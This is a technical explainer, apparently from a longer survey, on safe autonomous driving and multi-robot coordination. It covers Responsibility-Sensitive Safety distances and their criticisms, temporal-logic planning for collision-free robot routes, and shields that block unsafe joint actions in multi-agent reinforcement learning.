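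The fifth rule applies when another car visibly breaks the rules by failing to respond properly. A car that can then avoid a collision by braking or swerving must do so, provided it still meets its obligations to everyone else. The formal version also limits the swerve to the sideways acceleration that the lateral formula allows. At 0.2 m/s², moving two metres sideways takes about 4.5 seconds, so with values that low the rule permits only gentle swerves.

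### Responsibility as a requirement

A car is responsible for a crash if it was involved and did not make its proper response. Suppose the rear car in the first example is following at the minimum distance of 79 metres when the front car brakes at 7 m/s². If the rear car brakes too gently and hits the front car, the rear car is responsible. If the front car had braked at 9 m/s² and the rear car had done everything required of it but still hit it, the front car would be responsible. An investigator with an accurate recording of the crash could determine responsibility without statistics, which are needed to check the probability bounds and cost budgets used elsewhere.

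When every car can see every other, at least one car in any collision must have broken the rules. This no longer holds when some cars are hidden. In one example, a yellow car makes a permitted assumption and hits a stationary blue car. A red car has broken the rules but is not in the crash, and the paper leaves open whether it can be blamed.

They also prove that no collisions can occur if all road users follow the rules, including those for hidden areas, a result they call "utopia". The proof for hidden areas covers only views blocked by another road user. Where a building blocks the view, safety depends on hidden cars keeping to the assumed speed limit. The theorem also assumes that every car responds within ρ, brakes as hard as b_min whenever it has to, and knows where the others are and how fast they are moving. *Vision Zero* (2019), Mobileye's follow-up, claims only that accidents caused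 by driving decisions would become rare.

A single RSS car among human drivers is much less protected. It won't run into a car that brakes within the assumed limit, but others can still run into it.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) adds the philosophical objection that a vehicle can help other road users by departing from its proper response. A driver who is too close to the car in front might brake less than RSS requires so that an inattentive lorry driver behind doesn't hit them. If the driver then touches the car in front, they are responsible for that crash under RSS, and preventing the worse one doesn't count in their favour.

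### Friction, slopes and faulty measurements

The most detailed technical criticism comes from a project funded by Intel, Mobileye's parent company. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) checked the following-distance formula against ordinary mechanics and confirmed it for common situations, but found a gap.

The formula compares where the two cars stop. If the rear car has much better brakes than the front car, it can have a stopping point behind the front car's even though the two would have collided on the way. For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, and the response time and acceleration are the same as before. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the rear car needs almost 2 metres, because it gains 0.75 metres on the front car during the response time and another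 1.1 metres before their speeds match. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the rear car's b_min is smaller than b_max, and Koopman and colleagues add a formula for it.

It is harder to set a value for braking, because braking depends on the road. On a level road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, a car can brake at 4.9 m/s². On a 10% downhill slope, the same car can brake at only 3.9 m/s², which is below the 4 m/s² in the first example. Bends reduce braking further because the tyres also have to turn the car. The two cars may have different grip, since the front car can brake on a cleared tyre track while the one behind slides on ice beside it. The rear car also cannot know what brakes or tyres the front car has.

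Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances at 25 m/s for a range of braking abilities. The distances ranged from 1.4 metres, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with very poor brakes, to 727 metres, for a car on ice behind one that can stop almost instantly. No fixed distance suits both a dry road and an icy hill. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to measure danger in traffic, lists the same gaps in braking, road surface, slope and perception.

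Measurement errors matter even on a perfect road. If the sensors put the front car's speed at 31 m/s when it is really 30, the calculated distance in the first example drops from 79.1 to 75.3 metres, and a worst-case stop from that distance would end in a collision. The 2017 paper treats sensing as a separate problem, to be solved with redundant sensors. Koopman and colleagues reply that filtering the data can make a run of bad measurements less likely but can't rule it out, so the guarantee for a real car can't be absolute.

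Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small categories, such as driving at 54 to 56 mph on a fairly flat, dry, divided highway. RSS gives a worst-case distance for each category, and the car uses the one that matches its surroundings. On a good road, with braking of at least 0.6 g for the rear car and at most 1 g for the front car, the distance at 25 m/s is 40.5 metres. If the rear car can actually brake at only 0.3 to 0.4 g, it needs 100 metres. The proof holds only if the car has picked the right category, and they acknowledge that this choice is still probabilistic. They consider their version an improvement because it keeps the uncertainty in one place, and it does at least make clear that the choice of category has to be tested.

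### Too cautious?

At 30 m/s, the RSS distance of 79 metres is longer than the 60 metres given by the two-second rule. Other drivers will tend to move into such a gap, and the RSS car then has to drop back. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous test scenarios, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative and notes that steering can avoid some crashes that braking can't. At 30 m/s, braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes 112.5 metres. If the space alongside is free, a car accelerating sideways at 4 m/s² can move over two metres in one second, while travelling 30 metres forward.

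Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer that automated cars can have their own parameters because they react faster and brake better than human drivers. A car that responds in 0.1 seconds and reliably brakes at 6 m/s² needs only 23 metres in the same situation. That answers the complaint on dry roads, but the tyres may not be able to deliver 6 m/s² on wet ones.

Delay increases the safe distance for the same reason. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that run some of their driving software on remote computers. In the paper's first example, each extra tenth of a second of response time adds almost 5 metres to the safe distance.

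### Who sets the numbers?

Intel's *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes the RSS parameters as a "culturally sensitive" balance between safety and usefulness that can be adjusted to local expectations. Braking that would surprise drivers in one city may be normal in another. Local adjustment is a reasonable answer to the objection that the values are arbitrary, but it also means that "RSS-compliant" has no fixed meaning until someone publishes the values.

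The limits can also come from data. *SafeCast* (2025), a model that forecasts the movements of nearby vehicles, uses different RSS settings for motorways and cities, and infers the acceleration and braking limits from recorded trajectories. This makes the model less cautious. But recordings contain mostly ordinary driving, so the inferred b_max may be too low to cover the hardest braking that a car behind should expect.

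The main attempt at a common standard is IEEE 2846, which the engineering association IEEE released in April 2022. It defines the minimum assumptions that a developer must consider about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour in a set of driving scenarios. It does not prescribe RSS or any other model. It also doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, so it doesn't solve the problem of faulty measurements, and IEEE states that it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

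The companion document IEEE 3321 followed in April 2025. It explains how to identify the scenarios that apply, how to update the assumptions as a situation develops, and how to work towards numerical values. In a status report, IEEE (2026) announced an amendment, 2846a, that covers more scenarios and kinds of road user. The approved draft was on sale in May 2026, and formal publication was due that summer.

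The 2017 paper proposed that regulators set the parameters, but the IEEE group is a committee of companies. Its eight voting members in May 2026 were Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Mobileye was not a voting member, and government agencies such as the US Department of Transportation attended occasionally as observers. The standard has made developers' assumptions easier to compare, but the companies affected by the parameters still have most of the say over them.

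### RSS around a learned driver

RSS does not depend on how a car makes its decisions, so it can be combined with a trained policy. To preserve the guarantee, the policy may drive only while the RSS condition holds. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a system with an advanced controller, a simple controller that carries out the proper response, and a switch between them. The switch gives control to the simple controller when the distance becomes unsafe and returns it once the distance is comfortably safe again. The proof has to cover only the simple controller and the switch, so nobody has to trust the advanced controller.

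Programmers can use an open-source RSS library instead of writing the rules from scratch. According to *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), the library's developers have connected it to CARLA, a driving simulator, and to Baidu's Apollo driving platform. The paper also describes work that uses RSS as a mask in reinforcement learning, which blocks unsafe actions in both training and testing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) uses a similar worst-case braking distance as a formal traffic rule for a learning car, and applies it to vehicles behind the car as well as in front.

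Rules of this kind still fail when other drivers break the assumptions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (2019) found that a policy with a handcrafted safety rule kept crashing in simulated traffic. Adding a second safety module, which had learned from past driving to predict dangerous states, significantly reduced collisions. This suggests that prediction is still useful alongside worst-case rules. It is consistent with the RSS proof, which covers only drivers who stay within its limits.

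RSS can also be included in the reward, but the guarantee is then lost. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) trained a single car to cross intersections without traffic lights in CARLA. They converted the RSS distance into a penalty that is high when another vehicle is close and falls quickly beyond the safe distance. The table compares how cars trained with and without the risk terms performed at intersections they had not seen in training. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

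| Traffic density | Risk terms in reward | Collision | Off the road | Reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | No | 35.5% | 0.2% | 64.0% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 19.6% | 7.3% | 73.1% |
| 1.0 | No | 62.7% | 0.0% | 36.3% |
| 1.0 | Yes | 38.8% | 12.8% | 48.4% |

Collisions fell by about two fifths, but the car still crashed in a fifth to two fifths of its runs. It also left the road more often, which offset some of the improvement. At full density, collisions and off-road runs together fell from 62.7% to 51.6%. The improvement can't be credited to RSS alone, because the risk terms also included a fixed clearance around each vehicle and, for crossing traffic, used the time to collision instead of the RSS distance. As a reward term, RSS helped signal danger, but the car could still take the risk whenever making progress brought more reward.

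The responsibility rules are also useful for testing. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) trains a search algorithm to find situations in which a driving system fails. It adds RSS to the algorithm's reward, which helps separate crashes the car should have prevented from those in which, say, a pedestrian walks into the car.

When several cars learn together, responsibility can also determine which of them has to change. In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) train a group of cars to merge onto a motorway among simulated human drivers. The method estimates how much each car's action increases the risk of a bad outcome compared with the action a safe reference policy would have taken. A car that adds more risk has to reduce it more in the next training update, as far as it can without changing its policy too abruptly. In dense traffic, the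 method's crash rate was 56% lower than the best competing method's.

CARGO limits expected cost instead of using RSS distances. The cost combines collisions with a term that grows as the time to collision shrinks. That term is zero when two cars travel at the same speed, however close they are, although a separate reward encourages the cars to keep their distance. If both cars were travelling at 30 m/s with a gap of 5 metres, the term would be zero, while RSS with the parameters of the first example would require another 74 metres.

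## How is collision avoidance written and planned for robot teams in temporal logic?

A warehouse operator controls all the robots, unlike a car that follows RSS, which can't control other drivers. One computer can therefore choose every robot's route before any of them moves. In temporal-logic planning, the operator writes the mission and the safety rules as an LTL formula, and an algorithm searches for a joint plan that is guaranteed to satisfy it. Later methods for learning agents use the same kind of formulas and many of the same techniques.

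### From a map to a plan

An example corridor has three cells, numbered 1 to 3, and a passing bay B beside cell 2. The blue robot starts in cell 1 and must reach cell 3, while the orange robot starts in cell 3 and must reach cell 1. At each step, a robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell.

Once the workspace is divided into cells, the planner models each robot as a transition system with a set of states, a starting state, a list of possible moves, and labels for what is true in each state. Gujarathi and Saha (2021), in *MT*, also give each move a weight, such as the time or energy it takes. Here each robot has four states and ten moves, counting "stay" as a move.

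The planner then forms the product of the two systems. Each joint state gives both robots' positions, so (1, 3) means that blue is in cell 1 and orange is in cell 3. The product has 4 × 4 = 16 joint states and 10 × 10 = 100 joint moves.

Let b_c mean that blue is in cell c, and o_c that orange is. The formula has three parts:

- F (b₃ ∧ o₁): the robots eventually reach their goals, both at the same time.
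- G ¬(b_c ∧ o_c), for every cell c: they never share a cell.
- G ¬(b_c ∧ o_e ∧ X(b_e ∧ o_c)), for all neighbouring cells c and e: they never swap cells in one step.

The swap rule needs the operator X ("next") because the labels describe positions and not actions.

The planner translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, a machine that reads the labels of a run one step at a time. It accepts an infinite run if the run takes it through an accepting state infinitely often. Without the swap rule, the automaton needs only two states, "not there yet" and "done", and only "done" is accepting. It moves to "done" when both robots are at their goals. Neither state has a transition for a shared cell, so the automaton gets stuck on any run with such a collision and rejects it.

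The swap rule makes the automaton larger because, to detect a swap, its states must record whether the robots were just in neighbouring cells, and in which ones. There are six such arrangements, plus the case where none applies, so the automaton needs up to seven versions of each state, or 14 states in all. A planner can avoid this by deleting the six swap moves from the product instead.

Finally, the planner combines the product with the automaton and searches for a path that reaches an accepting state and can return to it. The plan therefore has a prefix that the robots carry out once and a suffix that they repeat forever. In this example, the prefix is the trip and the suffix is standing still. If the robots had to keep changing ends, the suffix would be a cycle.

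Deleting shared cells and swaps leaves 12 joint states and 48 joint moves, few enough to search by hand. From (1, 3) the search reaches two new states after one step, four more after two, another four after three, and the goal (3, 1) after four. One shortest plan is

(1, 3) → (2, 3) → (B, 2) → (2, 1) → (3, 1).

Blue pulls into the bay, orange passes, and blue drives on. The next table shows how the shortest plan depends on the rules.

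| What the rules forbid | Steps in the shortest plan | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2 | Both robots are in cell 2 at once |
| Sharing a cell | 3 | The robots swap cells 2 and 3 |
| Sharing and swapping | 4 | Blue uses the bay, and orange enters cell 2 as blue leaves it |
| Sharing, swapping and following | 6 | Each robot waits until the cell ahead is empty |

A planner that searches for the shortest plan will use any gap in the rules that saves a step. The guarantee covers only the formula as written, so someone has to check that the formula describes every kind of collision. An exhaustive search also shows when a mission is impossible. Without the bay, the planner would explore every state it could reach and report that no safe plan exists.

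### Why the product grows so fast

Ten robots on a map with 100 cells have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint states. A computer that examined a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to examine them all. Deleting the joint states in which robots share a cell barely helps, because about 63% of all joint states remain.

Gujarathi and Saha measured this growth on a mission in which robots repeatedly collect data at the same moment and then upload it. For two robots, the combined graph had 9,605 states and about 306,000 transitions on a 9 × 9 grid, and 2.8 million states and 127 million transitions on a 30 × 30 grid. Adding a third robot on the smaller grid multiplied the states by 50 and the transitions by almost 200. The standard method, which builds this graph and runs a shortest-path search on it, took 9,786 seconds for three robots on the smaller grid, and they could not get results from it for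 larger teams.

Their own planner keeps only the places in the graph that matter to the mission, such as the data stations, and marks the position of any robot without a current task as unknown. For two robots, the reduced graph has 15 states and 26 transitions, whatever the size of the grid. The planner uses this graph to decide which robot does what, then plans each robot's path separately and makes robots that arrive early wait for the others. With this planner, the three-robot problem took 0.61 seconds. Eight robots on a 30 × 30 grid took between 68 and 6,023 seconds, depending on the mission.

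*STyLuS* (Kantaros and Zavlanos, 2018) uses a different method to avoid building the product. Its planner grows a tree of joint states from the starting position. At each iteration, it picks a joint state from the tree, usually one from which the automaton is close to accepting, and works out which robots must be where for the automaton to advance. Those robots are likely to take the first step of their shortest paths there, while the others move at random. If the new joint state obeys the formula, the planner adds it to the tree.

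With ten robots and 100 cells, the combined graph has about 10²¹ states, including those of the automaton. The planner found a first plan in 1.1 seconds, using trees with 390 states in total. With 200 robots and 10,000 cells each, it took about 35 minutes on a laptop-class processor. Much of the speed comes from biasing the search towards useful moves. In a test with nine robots, the biased search first reached an accepting state after 0.42 seconds, while a search with uniform sampling took 1.34 hours.

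The probability that this method finds an existing plan approaches 1 as the number of iterations grows. If no plan exists, the search usually reaches its limit, which is less informative than the exhaustive planner's answer.

Long formulas are a separate obstacle because they can take a long time to translate into automata. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, mention a mission of collecting five keys and opening five doors whose translation alone took half an hour. They split a mission into a hierarchy of short formulas. For a job with three deliveries, one of which must come first, a single formula gives an automaton with 17 states and 102 transitions, while the hierarchy needs 8 states and 18 transitions in total. Their planner handled complex tasks with up to 30 robots in about three minutes,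 while the automata for the equivalent single formulas were still unfinished after an hour.

### Where to put the collision rule

These fast planners take advantage of robots' ability to do much of their work independently. Luo and Liu explicitly assume that each lowest-level formula breaks down into tasks that robots can carry out independently. A collision rule connects every robot's position with every other's at every step, so planners differ in where they put this rule.

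One option is to write collision avoidance into the temporal logic formula. Ten robots on a 10 × 10 grid make 45 pairs of robots, and the grid has 100 cells and 180 pairs of neighbouring cells. The formula needs 4,500 clauses to prevent two robots from sharing a cell and 16,200 to prevent them from swapping cells. Kantaros and Zavlanos include an "always not" clause in their test missions and note that it can express collision avoidance. But they build the clause from conditions that place particular robots in particular regions, so their main run times do not measure how much longer planning takes when every pair of robots must be kept apart.

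An experiment by Gujarathi and Saha gives some idea of how much collision rules add to planning time. To the mission in which robots collect data at the same moment, they added a rule that the robots may not use the same station. This resembles a rule against sharing a cell, but it applies at only four stations. For eight robots on the 30 × 30 grid, the planning time rose from 163 to 1,312 seconds.

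A second option is to leave the formula unchanged and reject unsafe joint states during the search. For ten robots, this means comparing 45 distances with a minimum distance R each time the planner considers a new joint state. Kantaros and Zavlanos tested this with ten robots and 1,000 cells, and the search took longer as R increased because the planner had to reject more samples. The bias can make this worse in tight spaces such as the small corridor, where both robots' shortest paths lead into cell 2.

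Checking distances only at each joint state also misses swaps, unless R is large enough to cover the movement in between. If two robots are at least R apart at the start and end of a step, and each travels at most s metres in a straight line at constant speed, they stay at least √(R² − s²) apart throughout the step, provided that R is at least s. For robots 0.6 metres wide that move up to 1 metre per step, R must therefore be at least √(0.6² + 1²) ≈ 1.17 metres. But if the corridor's cells are 1 metre apart, this makes the mission impossible. Neither robot can ever move, because entering cell 2 would put it only 1 metre from the other.

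The third option is to leave collisions to the robots' controllers. Unless the formula contains a collision rule, Gujarathi and Saha's planner ignores collisions and relies on a separate method to prevent them in real time. This works well in open spaces, where robots can drive around each other. In the corridor, the planner would return the two-step plan from the first row of the table, and the controllers would stop the robots face to face on either side of cell 2. The robots would be deadlocked, and nothing would make the planner send one of them into the bay.

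### Robots that run late

A plan may be free of collisions on paper and still fail if a robot is slow. Ulusoy, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Multi-Robot Optimal Path Planning with Temporal Logic Constraints*, analysed what happens when each robot's travel times can differ from the plan by a fraction ε. Suppose one robot should do something at time t₁ and another robot should do something at a later time t₂. The order can reverse if (1 + ε)t₁ > (1 − ε)t₂, or

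ε > (t₂ − t₁)/(t₁ + t₂).

If the two events are planned for 100 and 104 seconds, an error of about 2% is enough to reverse their order. With the same four-second gap an hour into the plan, an error of only 0.06% is enough. In a plan that repeats forever, any error will eventually reverse the order.

The solution makes the robots wait for each other once per cycle, so delays can't build up across cycles. It also restricts the planner to "trace-closed" formulas, whose truth doesn't depend on how different robots' events interleave, as long as each robot's own events stay in order. An example is "Each robot visits its own station again and again."

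Whether robots obey a rule against sharing a cell can depend on the order in which they move relative to each other. In the four-step plan, blue leaves cell 2 and then orange enters it. If orange enters before blue leaves, they collide, even though each robot has made its own moves in the correct order. The algorithm would therefore reject a mission that contained this rule. The researchers tested a mission in which two robots gathered and uploaded data on a small road network, and its formula did not include the distance between them.

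In the experiment, regular waiting limited the effect of delays. The plan allowed at most 57 seconds between uploads, and the calculated worst case with timing errors was 82.65 seconds. In a 13-minute run with real robots, the longest interval was 64 seconds. Without the waiting, it reached 92 seconds after about six and a half minutes. Planning took 35 minutes for only two robots and 5,224 joint states.

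To avoid collisions, the robots would have to wait for each other much more often. If they synchronise after every step and following is forbidden, no robot enters a cell that another is using during the same step, so differences in speed can't cause a collision. In the corridor, this takes six steps instead of four, plus the time spent waiting.

### Measuring the margin

Planning on a grid also leaves out where the robots are between cells. Luo, Kantaros and Zavlanos (2019), in *An Abstraction-Free Method for Multi-Robot Temporal Logic Optimal Control Synthesis*, plan with continuous positions instead. They exclude the operator X because continuous time has no next moment, and without X the swap rule above can't be written. Their planner joins points with straight lines, and each line may cross a region's boundary at most once. This prevents a robot from cutting through a forbidden region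 between two points outside it, a problem much like the missed swap. The rule applies to each robot's path separately, so keeping two robots apart requires a further condition. The fastest version of the planner found plans for 56 robots in 374 seconds on average.

Signal temporal logic (STL) is designed for continuous quantities. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured values, such as "the distance is at least 0.6 metres", and its operators can have time limits. G_[0,10] φ means φ holds throughout the next ten seconds, and F_[0,10] φ means φ holds at some moment in those ten seconds.

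An STL formula also has a margin, usually called its robustness. A positive margin means that the formula is true and a negative one that it is false. The size shows by how much. The margin follows a few rules:

- For "x ≥ c", it is x − c.
- For "not φ", it is the margin of φ with the sign reversed.
- For "φ and ψ", it is the smaller of the two margins, and for "φ or ψ" the larger.
- For "always φ", it is the smallest margin of φ over the time interval, and for "eventually φ" the largest.

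Suppose two robots drive at 1 m/s along paths that cross at a right angle. Blue reaches the crossing after 5 seconds and orange after 7. They are closest after 6 seconds, when each is 1 metre from the crossing and the distance between them is √2 ≈ 1.41 metres. The formula

G_[0,10] (distance ≥ 0.6)

therefore has a margin of 0.81 metres. Each robot could be up to 0.4 metres from its planned position at any moment without violating the formula. If orange arrived only half a second after blue, the smallest distance would be 0.35 metres and the margin −0.25. A planner can use these numbers to improve a bad plan, since each extra second between the arrivals adds 0.71 metres to the margin. A plain "false" gives no such guidance.

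Computers usually evaluate the margin at separate moments, which brings back the swap problem. Two robots that take one second to trade places between cells 1 metre apart have a margin of 0.4 metres at the start and end, but −0.6 metres in the middle. If the distance between them changes by at most 2 m/s, sampling it every 0.1 seconds overestimates the smallest distance by at most 0.1 metres. A measured margin above 0.1 metres therefore rules out a collision.

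### A traffic rule with a deadline

Time limits are useful for traffic rules, which often give drivers a moment to react. If another car cuts in, for instance, the driver behind can't restore the safe distance instantly. Suppose a rule allows three seconds. With O_[0,3] for "at some moment in the last three seconds", it becomes

G ( (the other car is directly ahead ∧ ¬O_[0,3] it cut in) → gap ≥ d_min ).

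In ordinary LTL, with ten steps per second, the same three seconds would take a chain of 30 nested operators.

The safe distance d_min can come from RSS. With the values from the first RSS example, it is 79 metres when both cars drive at 30 m/s. Suppose a car cuts in 50 metres ahead and stays at 30 m/s. If the rear car brakes gently at 2 m/s², the gap grows and the safe distance shrinks as it slows. The two become equal at about 53 metres after about 1.7 seconds, well before the deadline.

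If the car cuts in only 20 metres ahead, the same braking is not enough. After three seconds the gap is 29 metres and the safe distance is 34, so the margin is −5 metres. Braking at 3 m/s² restores the safe distance in about 2.3 seconds.

The formula permits any gap during the first three seconds after a car cuts in, so a separate rule has to forbid a crash in that time. A car that keeps weaving in and out restarts the three seconds each time. The formula also applies only to the driver behind, so the car that cuts in needs its own rule.

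### From planning to learning

Every planner in this section starts with a model of what the robots can do and where each move leads, but a learning agent often has no such model. The formula and the automaton are still useful, because the automaton only needs to read the labels of what happens. It can run alongside the agents and track the mission. An agent that sees the automaton's state as well as its surroundings can tell, for example, whether it has already collected a parcel.

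The automaton can also supply the reward, with points for each step towards acceptance and a penalty for breaking a rule. With STL, the margin can serve as the reward, since it measures how close the agents came to a collision. But such a reward has the same weakness as a penalty for crashing, because agents can still break a rule if they gain enough reward elsewhere.

Adding up the safety margin at each step can give robots that crash a higher reward than robots that don't. Suppose the reward at each step is the distance between two robots minus 0.6 metres. Robots that stay 5.6 metres apart for nine steps and then crash at zero distance collect 9 × 5 − 0.6 = 44.4, while robots that stay 1 metre apart for ten steps collect only 4. Scoring each run by its smallest margin solves this problem within a run, but averaging across runs can still favour a policy that sometimes crashes. A policy with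 a smallest margin of 2 metres in 99 runs and −0.6 in the hundredth averages 1.97. Training would select it over a policy with a smallest margin of 0.5 metres in every run, although the formula allows only the second.

The automaton can't prevent a crash, because it rejects a run only after the violation has happened, and the robots may have needed to stop several steps earlier. To block a dangerous action in time, the system has to determine which joint actions can still lead to a safe future, which requires at least a rough model of how the world responds to them.

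## How does a shield block a colliding joint action?

A shield is a program that checks each joint action before the robots carry it out and replaces any that could make a collision unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) developed the method for a single learning agent. In 2021, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues adapted it to several agents, giving multi-agent reinforcement learning its first safety guarantee stated in linear temporal logic.

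The shield needs only a coarse model of the environment. In the six-cell corridor, the model mainly has to track the distance d, which is blue's cell number minus orange's. That reduces 36 pairs of positions to 11 distances, from −5 to 5. The model can leave out the rewards and the robots' goals. For a search-and-rescue team, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest building the model from low-resolution satellite images. Those images would be too crude for planning routes, so the robots would still have to learn their way around.

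### Safety as a game

The shield's construction starts with two automata. One is the model, which reads the current distance and the joint action and moves to the next distance. From d = −1, for example, (stay, left) leads to d = 0. The other automaton comes from the safety formula. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' version for the corridor lists the dangerous joint actions of neighbouring robots one by one:

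A shield blocks any joint action that would violate its safety formula. The formula below requires that two agents on a line never share a position (d = 0, where d is the first agent's position minus the second's). When the agents are one step apart, it also forbids them from moving toward each other, and forbids either one from moving into the other while the other stays. Each pair lists the first agent's action and then the second's, and G means "always":

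G ¬( d = 0
  ∨ (d = −1 ∧ ((stay, left) ∨ (right, left) ∨ (right, stay)))
  ∨ (d = 1 ∧ ((stay, right) ∨ (left, right) ∨ (left, stay))) ).

Combining the two automata gives a two-player safety game. In each round, the environment determines what the shield observes, and the other player picks a joint action for the whole team. The team loses if the formula's automaton ever reaches a violating state. The robots count as one player, even if they compete for rewards, because the shield can overrule all of them.

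The winning region W is the set of game states from which the team can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how to compute it by working backwards. The algorithm starts with the states that already violate the formula. It then adds every state from which the environment can force the game into that set, and repeats this until no states are left to add. The remaining states are the winning region. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the game.

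Let δ(g, l, a) be the state that follows when the team takes joint action a in game state g after observation l. The shield's output is

- a, if δ(g, l, a) is in W;
- otherwise a joint action ā for which δ(g, l, ā) is in W, chosen so that it changes as few agents' actions as possible.

If the robots start in W, they never leave it, because every state in W has at least one joint action that keeps them in W, and the shield allows only such actions. No state in W violates the formula, so the robots never collide. The proof covers the first random moves of training as well as the finished policy, because it does not depend on the learning algorithm or on how much the agents have learned.

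### Working through the corridor

The table shows what the shield does when blue is to the left of orange and both are away from the ends of the corridor. Blue's move is listed first in each joint action.

| Distance | Chosen joint action | Result without a shield | Safe replacements that change one robot's move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | (right, left) | Robots in neighbouring cells | None needed |
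| −2 | (right, left) | Both in the middle cell | (stay, left), (left, left), (right, stay), (right, right) |
| −1 | (stay, left) | Both in blue's cell | (stay, stay), (stay, right), (left, left) |
| −1 | (right, left) | Robots swap cells | (left, left), (right, right) |

In the paper's example, an orange robot drives towards a stationary blue robot in the next cell. The shield changes the joint action from (stay, left) to (stay, stay) and gives orange a punishment of −1. Blue's action was not at fault, so the shield leaves it unchanged and does not punish blue.

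When two robots are two cells apart, the formula does not list (right, left) at d = −2, so its automaton would accept that joint action and report a violation one step later, when both robots are already in the middle cell. The game lets the shield block the joint action before it happens, because it leads to the state with d = 0, which lies outside the winning region.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues call their principle minimal interference. The shield corrects a joint action only if it is unsafe, and then changes as few robots' moves as it can. When two neighbouring robots drive at each other, stopping both would change two moves, so the shield has to reverse one robot instead. The principle doesn't determine which robot should give way. A shield that always picked the same one would be just as safe, but it would make that robot do all the waiting.

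In this corridor, each joint action leads to exactly one new distance, so the environment doesn't affect the outcome. If the floor were slippery, any robot's move could fail. At d = −1, the joint action (right, right) would then be dangerous, because orange might slip while blue drives into it. The same applies to (left, left). The shield would therefore allow only four of the nine joint actions at this distance, compared with six on a dry floor.

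The shield sometimes has to look further ahead. Suppose each robot obeys its commands one step late, as a heavy vehicle might. If two robots are two cells apart and driving towards each other, they will collide in the middle cell whatever the shield does. Robots driving towards each other from four cells apart will be two cells apart after the next step, so the shield must order at least one of them to stop while they are still four cells apart. If the robots reacted at once, the shield could safely wait until they were two cells apart.

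### Learning behind a shield

After a correction, each agent receives the reward for the joint action that the robots carried out, and the agents whose moves the shield changed also receive a punishment. This teaches them to avoid unsafe moves without crashing. But a penalty can't guarantee that the agents stop choosing those moves. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a shield of this kind has to stay on after training. They also consider leaving out the punishment, in which case an agent may never learn to avoid an unsafe move, because the shield replaces it with a safe one.

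In another arrangement, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from before it acts. This is convenient for a single agent. When several agents choose separately, there is no single list for each robot, because whether an action is safe can depend on what the others choose. At d = −2, for example, "right" is safe for blue only if orange does not choose "left".

With a single agent, the proof that a learning algorithm converges still holds under a fixed shield, because the environment and shield together behave like another environment with fixed rules. Multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithms generally have no such proof even without a shield, so ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could only test whether learning still worked.

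### One shield per region

A central shield checks the moves of all the robots together, so it faces the same exponential growth as a planner that searches a whole team's joint states. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

A central shield for cars can also take too long to compute. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to compute one for two controlled cars following a third. They stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3% complete. At a steady pace, it would have taken more than 16 days. Reducing the maximum distance between cars from 200 metres to 50 cut the computation time to 78 minutes.

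ElSayed-Aly and colleagues solve this by dividing the map into regions and giving each region its own "factored" shield. In the corridor, one shield could cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. Each shield solves a smaller game and can monitor only a limited number of robots at once. Shields aren't tied to particular robots, so a robot that crosses a border sends a request to leave one shield and join the other.

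Suppose blue is staying in cell 3 and orange tries to move from cell 4 to cell 3. The left shield receives the pair (stay, join), which would put both robots in cell 3, so it blocks the request to join. The right shield may have allowed orange's request to leave, but a robot can cross only if both shields allow the move. Orange therefore stays in cell 4.

That refusal could endanger a third robot that was about to enter cell 4 behind orange. To prevent this, the right shield must keep other robots out of a cell until the robot inside has left, because its attempt to leave might be blocked.

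The argument for correctness covers three situations:

- If no robot crosses a border, each shield keeps its own region free of collisions. The regions together cover the whole map, so the whole team is safe.
- If a robot crosses with the agreement of both shields, the move is safe in both regions.
- If either shield refuses, the robot stays where it is, and the shield for that region has already allowed for this.

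The last step requires a default action that is always safe. For robots on a grid, that action is to stay put. An aeroplane can't do this, so its designers would need another default, such as circling in reserved airspace.

Treating every departure as uncertain makes factored shields more cautious than a central one. In a line of robots moving right, a central shield can let the robot in cell 2 enter cell 3 just as another leaves it for cell 4. If factored shields have a border between cells 3 and 4, the robot in cell 2 has to wait a step. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that this waiting added steps on grid maps with four agents. Their alternative gives each agent a shield that moves with it and merges the shields of agents that come close together. It also prevented all collisions on these maps,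 and the agents reached their goals in fewer steps.

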